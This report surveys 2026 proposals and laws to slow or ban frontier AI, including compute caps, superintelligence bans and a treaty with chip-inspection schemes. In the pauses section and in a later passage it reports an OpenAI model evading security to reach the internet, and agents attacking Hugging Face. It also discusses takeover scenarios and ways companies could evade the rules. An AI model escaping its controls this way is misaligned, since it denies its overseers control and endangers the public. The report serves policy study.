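This is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's rule about older models. The same wait slows a company more when new models arrive more often. Mythos Preview came 134 days after an earlier Anthropic model. At that interval, a 14-day wait takes up about a tenth of the time between models, and a 90-day wait takes up about two-thirds. If new models came every month, a 90-day wait would keep researchers three generations behind.

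Amodei's proposal is still mild compared with Gan's scenario, in which companies would have to use research models 21 months old to delay progress by a year. Companies could also evade it, since it exempts safety work, which is hard to tell apart from capability work. They might also make many small improvements so that no single model counted as an advance.

### Pauses and releases

OpenAI slowed its own development before any law required it to. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an internal model got round security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which the company said put it at a competitive disadvantage. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

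Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Companies continued to release other models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. A Google employee had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. After shelving one model, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

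Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies. The public would also know less about how capable the newest models were.

### Rivals at home and in China

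The most common objection to slowing down is that others won't. Anthropic took this view in June, when it supported a pause only if several leading companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). A person quoted by Scientific American that month doubted that even Musk would slow down, let alone China. An American law would bind all American competitors, but not Chinese ones.

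Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is far from an agreement on the pace of development.

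The AI Futures Project replies that America can slow down to a limited extent without losing its lead. It puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. If China came close, America could speed up again. American companies also don't protect their models well enough to stop a determined government from stealing them. Racing ahead might therefore give China the same systems almost immediately, and a company that used a slowdown to improve its security could end up with a longer lead.

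Amodei would protect America's lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft or copying of American models. These measures would make a domestic slowdown safer, but Chinese officials are unlikely to see them as an invitation to cooperate, so an international slowdown may become harder to negotiate.

These replies support a slowdown of months, and they depend on estimates of America's lead, which could be wrong. If America could delay by only six months, Gan's minimum productivity for safety research would rise from 0.57 to about 0.72 of the value he assumes. A slowdown of several years would need China's agreement.

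The race objection also assumes that winning is safe, but winning offers little protection if the winner is likely to lose control of its own AI. The objection is therefore much stronger for people who think the leading company would probably control its AI than for those who accept the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk estimate.

### The advantage to incumbents

Critics also point out that the companies asking for limits would benefit from them. Futurism argued after Anthropic's June statement that a slowdown would secure the company's lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said of the November essay that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. He added that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

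Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the outside evaluators would come from a small movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The company had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so it stood to gain a lot from favourable rules.

Self-interest doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and Anthropic is giving up time and sales by delaying its own model. The company with the best model for research would also lose the most from a waiting period. But the critics are right that a company shouldn't choose its own inspectors. A government could appoint them, pay them from a levy on all developers and exclude people with recent ties to the companies they inspect. Minimum shares of computation would help too, because they apply equally to every frontier company and leave officials less discretion than a risk ceiling.

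Another criticism is that there is little to slow down. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, said that Anthropic's June statement showed only faster coding under human control. METR has since found that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to develop them. This finding supports the claim that progress has sped up, but it doesn't show that AI can build its successors without people.

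### Too little slowing

Other critics think the proposals would barely slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

For a rough sense of scale, six weeks of safety research would remove about 11 percent of the later hazard at the rate Gan assumes. If only one of three equally dangerous companies did this research while the others continued at full speed, the total chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent. The effect would be larger if the other companies adopted what Anthropic learned. A delay of a few weeks by one company is therefore useful mainly as an example to others.

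Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. thezvi points out that only the first reason depends on other countries. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone relevant joined, and to explain how Anthropic would find out if it could no longer build AI safely.

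### A hazard that nobody can measure

A risk ceiling requires an estimate of the risk, and no assessor can yet produce one that others have reason to trust. If assessors consistently reported a third of the true risk, three companies each assessed at the ceiling of 1 percent a month would together create a 66 percent chance of catastrophe in a year. A year without a catastrophe wouldn't reveal the mistake, because even at the true level of risk there would be a one-in-three chance of such a year.

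Even defining an AI takeover is hard. The AI Futures Project notes that it would probably happen in many stages. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, comes after governments have lost the power to intervene. An early sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, is more useful, but people may not agree that it counts as a takeover.

The group proposes starting with things that inspectors can count. The government could require a small minimum share of computation to go to safety research now and learn how to check it, while assessors practise estimating risk with no penalties tied to the results. This seems sensible, because the simpler rules don't depend on a trusted estimate of risk. But the levels they set would still be guesses until someone measures how much safety research reduces the danger.

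The group also claims that the US government could require companies to slow down today, with almost no preparation. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's proposals disagreed, because no existing statute explicitly mentions shares of computation, frontier training runs or caps on capability. An agency that imposed such limits would therefore have a weak legal basis. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, and the reader doubted that it could do so before the AI systems in question arrived.

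## Writing a limit into law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and legislators in Washington and London have proposed banning superintelligence. In this report, "catastrophe" means mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Statutes use the word more broadly, and in California a "catastrophic risk" can involve as few as 51 deaths.

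### Duties above a line

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU's market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a probability.

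A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after learning that it will. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. If it does all this, it may train a model of any size.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to setting a cap. Companies can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties. For each major danger, signatories define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They add a safety margin and promise to continue with development, release or use only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

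A company's promise to stop carries more weight when a regulator reads its reports, but the company still decides what counts as acceptable risk. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts haven't agreed on a definition either.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint experts to examine a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It could therefore stop the sale of an individual model in Europe if it found a serious risk. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission would have little power over a company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and used it only to build the next one, which is what people who worry about recursive self-improvement fear.

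California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of that gap. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Fifty separate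 attacks that each did $100 million of damage wouldn't count, although the total damage would be five times the limit.

SB 53 turns a company's voluntary policy into a legal obligation, but the company can rewrite the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented it.

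New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Legislators dropped this ban after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, and the final law closely follows California's. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban. Illinois's SB 315 is a related measure.

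| Law | Applies above | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

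None of these three laws caps development. The American fines are also small for the companies that could face them. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine would cost it $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above a set threshold and to share the results of their safety tests, but it didn't cap development either. President Trump was able to revoke it without asking Congress.

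All these laws rely on incident reports to alert officials to problems, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* observes that the European reporting duty depends on the definition of a "serious incident". Under the AI Act, this is an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face did so little damage that a company could plausibly argue that a repeat of it wasn't a serious incident. When a disaster can happen only once, regulators need to hear about near misses, so a definition based on completed harm is a poor fit.

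### Powers to stop a model

Some proposals would let officials intervene even if a model has not crossed a set limit. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to do so. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that British MPs have proposed an amendment letting the government close data centres in an AI emergency.

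Emergency powers avoid the difficulty of choosing a threshold years in advance, but they depend on somebody noticing the emergency. OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing only after the attack on Hugging Face. A government would presumably find out even later, and a shutdown order wouldn't reach copies of a model on servers abroad.

Other bills would make federal testing a condition of release. S. 2938, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but only Congress could approve it, according to Congress Docket. A draft from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn includes the same kind of testing programme, and her office says a developer couldn't deploy an advanced system until it had met the programme's requirements.

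The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a role for independent verification organisations. The draft defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", among other terms, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. If enacted, it would at least bring the question of tolerable AI risk into federal law, which has no existing statute addressing it.

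### The American ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone in the US to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

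The sponsors had narrowed the definition by then. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could have charged companies over products they were selling. The word "most" in the narrower definition sets a higher bar, but whether a model meets it depends on how a court counts domains. A model might beat people in 60 of 100 university subjects but only 40 of 100 occupations.

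In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026) says the branch about destruction would arguably cover a narrow model that can design a pathogen. That reading seems too broad if the system itself must be able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, because a design program that waits for a person's instructions does neither. But Ganglani is right that lawyers for the bill and for the companies could argue about this for years, and that people at risk of prison would want to know the answer before they started training.

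The bill would also immediately pause work on systems whose training uses 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

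This design gives the executive branch a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. An administration that disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules, while one that liked it could leave a few posts empty for years. Developers could also evade the threshold, since by the usual formula DeepSeek's V3 took only a third of 10^25 FLOP to train. Casar said in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* that the bill would also halt certain dangerous abilities, including AI that develops new AI, and these would matter more than computation for a small but dangerous model.

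A court could force a company that broke the law to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors call this the corporate death penalty. Company decision-makers and others who recklessly violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. These penalties would probably deter a large company much more than a $1 million fine. They wouldn't deter a developer in another country, so the bill also directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

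Sanders had already tried to limit building directly. In March 2026 he introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could easily check compliance, because a data centre is hard to hide during construction. But companies could keep using the chips they already had and train more capable models with better algorithms.

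### The British ban

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the UK's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

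ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, published before Sobel introduced the bill, sets out how the ban would work, though the text before Parliament may differ. The draft would make it a crime to develop artificial superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and a court would have to order the model's weights destroyed.

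The draft's practical effect depends less on its definition of superintelligence than on what it calls precursors. These include skill at cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. If a company's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company ignored the risk, or went ahead where a reasonable person would have stopped. Nearly every frontier model of 2026 has improved at hacking, so the presumption would apply to most of the industry.

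The draft treats automated AI research even more strictly. Anyone who intentionally pursued it would face the same penalties as someone who built a superintelligence. This category covers AI that materially influences the aims or methods of AI research, unless a person has approved those aims or methods before each important stage. Frontier companies already use AI to help develop their next models, so they would have to add many human approvals or stop much of this work in Britain.

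To catch hidden training, the government could require companies that supply AI computing power to register. They would record who their customers are, how much computation each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, registered or not, would have to report customers it suspected of breaking the law. These rules would resemble those that make banks look for money laundering, and would have a similar weakness, because a customer could spread its work across several suppliers so that none of them sees anything suspicious.

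Before imposing precautions on developers, the government would also have to give Parliament an assessment of the dangers and its reasons for thinking the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary. It would have to review this assessment at least every six months. Of the bills described here, this one comes closest to requiring a safety case from regulators.

The draft also contains a small error of the kind that can make a law fail. The clause that punishes developers for ignoring precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which covers the government's duty to review its assessment, instead of 13(9), which contains the offence. Parliament's lawyers would presumably correct this before the bill became law.

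### One model under both definitions

Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a hacking agent that breaks into well-defended networks better than any human team. It can disable a police force's communications and copy itself to rented servers faster than investigators can find the copies. It is worse than an ordinary graduate at medicine, law, engineering and most other mental work, and it couldn't plan anything as complicated as overthrowing a government.

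Under the American bill, this agent wouldn't count as superintelligent, because it doesn't beat people in most domains and couldn't destroy or disempower humanity. The pause would still apply to it because of the amount of computation used to train it. Once the pause ended, the company could apply for a charter, though the department would probably require it to remove the agent's ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

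The same agent is probably superintelligent under the British definition, because it can make the police ineffective and so seriously damage national security. Its developers could go to prison for life, even though the agent would fail an ordinary university exam.

Now suppose the company changes the agent so that it is better than people at most mental work but can't hack, manipulate anyone or control equipment. It runs in a sealed building, where it only answers scientists' questions. The American bill would ban it however safe it was. In Britain it would be legal to operate unless prosecutors could show that its abilities would let it defeat the authorities.

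| Definition | Hacking agent | Sealed generalist |
|---|---|---|
| US bill: beats people in most domains | No | Yes |
| US bill: can destroy or disempower humanity | No | Probably not |
| UK bill: can defeat the authorities and damage national security | Probably | Probably not |

The British test is more directly tied to the harm, because its criterion is whether people could still stop the system. But a developer would find it harder to apply during training, since the result depends on how good the police and armed forces are as well as on the model. If Britain improved its cyber defences, a banned system could become legal without anyone changing the system.

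It may also be unrealistic to expect a strong general model to lack dangerous skills. People who are good at most mental work can usually learn to hack, and a superhuman model would presumably learn faster. If so, the definitions would tend to classify very capable general systems the same way and differ mainly on narrow ones.

Legislators are still writing new definitions of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that the British amendment on emergency shutdowns defines it as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The "and" means the hacking agent would qualify only if it could do all three, so a system that counted as superintelligent under one British measure might not count under the other.

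### Whether the bans could pass

The American bill remains in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

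The new Congress could hold hearings on it, but passing it would be difficult whichever party leads each chamber. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, which seems likely, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Narrower bills with sponsors from both parties, such as the one on shutdown powers, have a better chance, though they would also need the president's signature or the same two-thirds majority.

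The British bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government wouldn't support this one but was considering narrower measures against threats to national security. The government had told Parliament in November 2025 that people must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously and that existing rules already covered AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

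Some members of the governing party want more. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that Labour promised to regulate the most powerful models and should do so by outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence. A British ban would have a limited direct effect, because most frontier companies are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it could move the banned work to California. ControlAI mainly hopes that a British law would be a first step towards an international one.

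### A treaty to cap computation

The most detailed proposal for an international ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that works on AI risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require countries to declare and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI models.

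MIRI's limit is far below current practice. GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took about 20 times as much computation to train as the limit allows. Aguirre's suggested cap of 10^27 FLOP, also meant to prevent superintelligence, is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. This gap suggests how uncertain the right number is.

The treaty would require countries to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a cluster of n chips reaches a total of C FLOP after

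t = C / (n × 4 × 10^14)

seconds. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a government can safely ignore a cluster of that size. A thousand chips would need 29 days. Someone could run them on about 1.4 megawatts, including cooling, and hide them in an ordinary warehouse.

Inspectors therefore have to know where the chips are before anyone hides them. It helps that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, because they could give each chip a serial number that inspectors could use to track it to its data centre. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to find. Smugglers have already moved restricted chips into China, and a country with its own chip factories could keep some of the output secret.

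Inspectors also have to find out what the declared chips are doing. Ten thousand H100s could complete a forbidden run in three days, probably between two inspections. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check afterwards:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint identifies the weights without revealing them.
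2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the records.
4. They repeat small parts of the recorded training to make sure that it really produces those weights.

If a secret run used a fraction f of a country's declared chips, and inspectors checked k chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of the guilty chips is

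1 − (1 − f)^k

If a run used 10,000 of a million chips, or 1 percent, 300 random checks would find it about 95 percent of the time. A run on 1,000 chips would take about 3,000 checks to find with the same probability. The method is promising because inspectors don't have to examine every chip or see a company's trade secrets. But engineers would have to build the fingerprinting into chips and protect it from tampering by a government that owns the chips. Random checks on declared chips also can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

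Better algorithms would gradually make the treaty ineffective if nothing else changed. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, training that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. The 16-chip cluster that the treaty does not cover could then do it in 18 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. This ban would be much harder to verify, because a researcher can do some of the work with a notebook, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

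A country that broke the treaty could face sanctions at first, and other members could eventually use force to disable its data centres. Threatening a nuclear power in this way would be extremely dangerous. Supporters reply that letting it build an uncontrollable superintelligence would be worse. That reply works only if the governments making the threat are confident about what is in the data centre, so weak verification makes both cheating and war more likely. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but accept that the political will didn't exist.

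### Statements and talks

Several public statements have tried to create that will. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely, and "strong public buy-in". The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The statement leaves open who would judge whether scientists agreed and how anyone would measure public support. Petitions normally leave such details out, but a treaty would have to specify them, because the ban would end when both conditions were met.

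A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people had asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples of what to prohibit included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. With a few weeks left, governments seem very unlikely to meet the deadline.

Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The arrangement doesn't limit what either country may build, has no inspectors and sets no penalty for leaving. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if AI agents from one country attacked the other without their developers' knowledge. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline before their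 first arms control treaties, though they had decades of experience with nuclear weapons by the time they agreed to inspect each other's sites.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord asks the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It doesn't set a maximum for capability, computation or risk. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

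Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that withdrew would probably face only embarrassment, though one that lied publicly about keeping its promises might break consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive claims. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that the accord follows the pattern of a June executive order, under which developers can voluntarily show the government new models before release.

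The auditors are the accord's most useful feature, if they are independent. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and the agencies gave many bad securities their highest grade. An AI auditor that a developer hires and can replace would have a similar incentive to be lenient. Auditors also need a stated limit on risk to audit against. Without one, they can confirm that a company followed its own procedures but not that the procedures were strict enough.

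A voluntary accord has the advantage of speed. The companies agreed to it within weeks of Amodei's call for a slowdown, while the EU took more than three years to get from the Commission's first proposal to a law in force. An accord could also make legislation easier to pass, since companies would find it hard to object to a law that required what they had already promised. Senator Sanders is sceptical of such promises. In his office's announcement of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he presented the ban as necessary because companies were losing control of their technology. His office said they had taken no meaningful steps to keep their earlier promises to halt. That was slightly unfair, because OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, though it decided for itself when to resume.

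### The case against caps

Trump is the most powerful opponent of a binding limit. He told the UN General Assembly in September that America "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. In December 2025 he also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He mainly worries that limits would let China overtake the US.

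Supporters of a treaty answer that an agreement binding both countries would leave neither behind. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on a verification system nobody has built yet. Until one exists, a president who distrusts China has a reason to refuse a treaty, and refusing makes it less likely that anyone will build one. The two governments could develop inspection methods together before either agreed to a cap, which would cost little and wouldn't slow either of them down.

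A more practical objection to differing state laws is that a company that has to satisfy 50 states might spend its time on paperwork instead of safety. This is a weak argument against the frontier AI laws of California and New York, which are similar so far, and Congress could solve the problem by passing a single national standard. It is a bad argument for cancelling the state laws without replacing them.

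Some critics think legislators are acting too early. Ganglani says that a law that jails researchers over something "nobody can yet define" is a statement of fear. Criminal laws do need to be unusually clear, and American courts can strike one down if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The sponsors could reduce this problem by attaching prison sentences to conduct that people can check, such as training above a stated amount of computation without a licence. The regulator that grants the licences could then decide the harder question of what counts as superintelligence.

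That would give the regulator great power over a valuable industry. A department that issues charters could favour companies with friends in government, or reject newcomers because it is used to working with established firms. A fixed computation cap leaves less room for favouritism because it is the same for everyone, but it goes out of date and treats careful and careless developers alike. Legislators could require the regulator to publish its reasons, and could let companies appeal to a court. Neither safeguard would help much if most people who understood the technology worked for the companies or hoped to.

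A cap also becomes more burdensome over time. At first it affects a few companies with huge data centres. As algorithms improve, the same protection requires limits on smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually on research and on computers that ordinary businesses own. Opponents fear that governments would end up watching everyone who programs a computer. Defenders can reply that a cap only has to last until people know how to build powerful AI safely, but the bans in the American and British bills have no expiry date. Going by MIRI's own figures, a cap on computation alone might work for only a few years before enforcing it required a ban on research.
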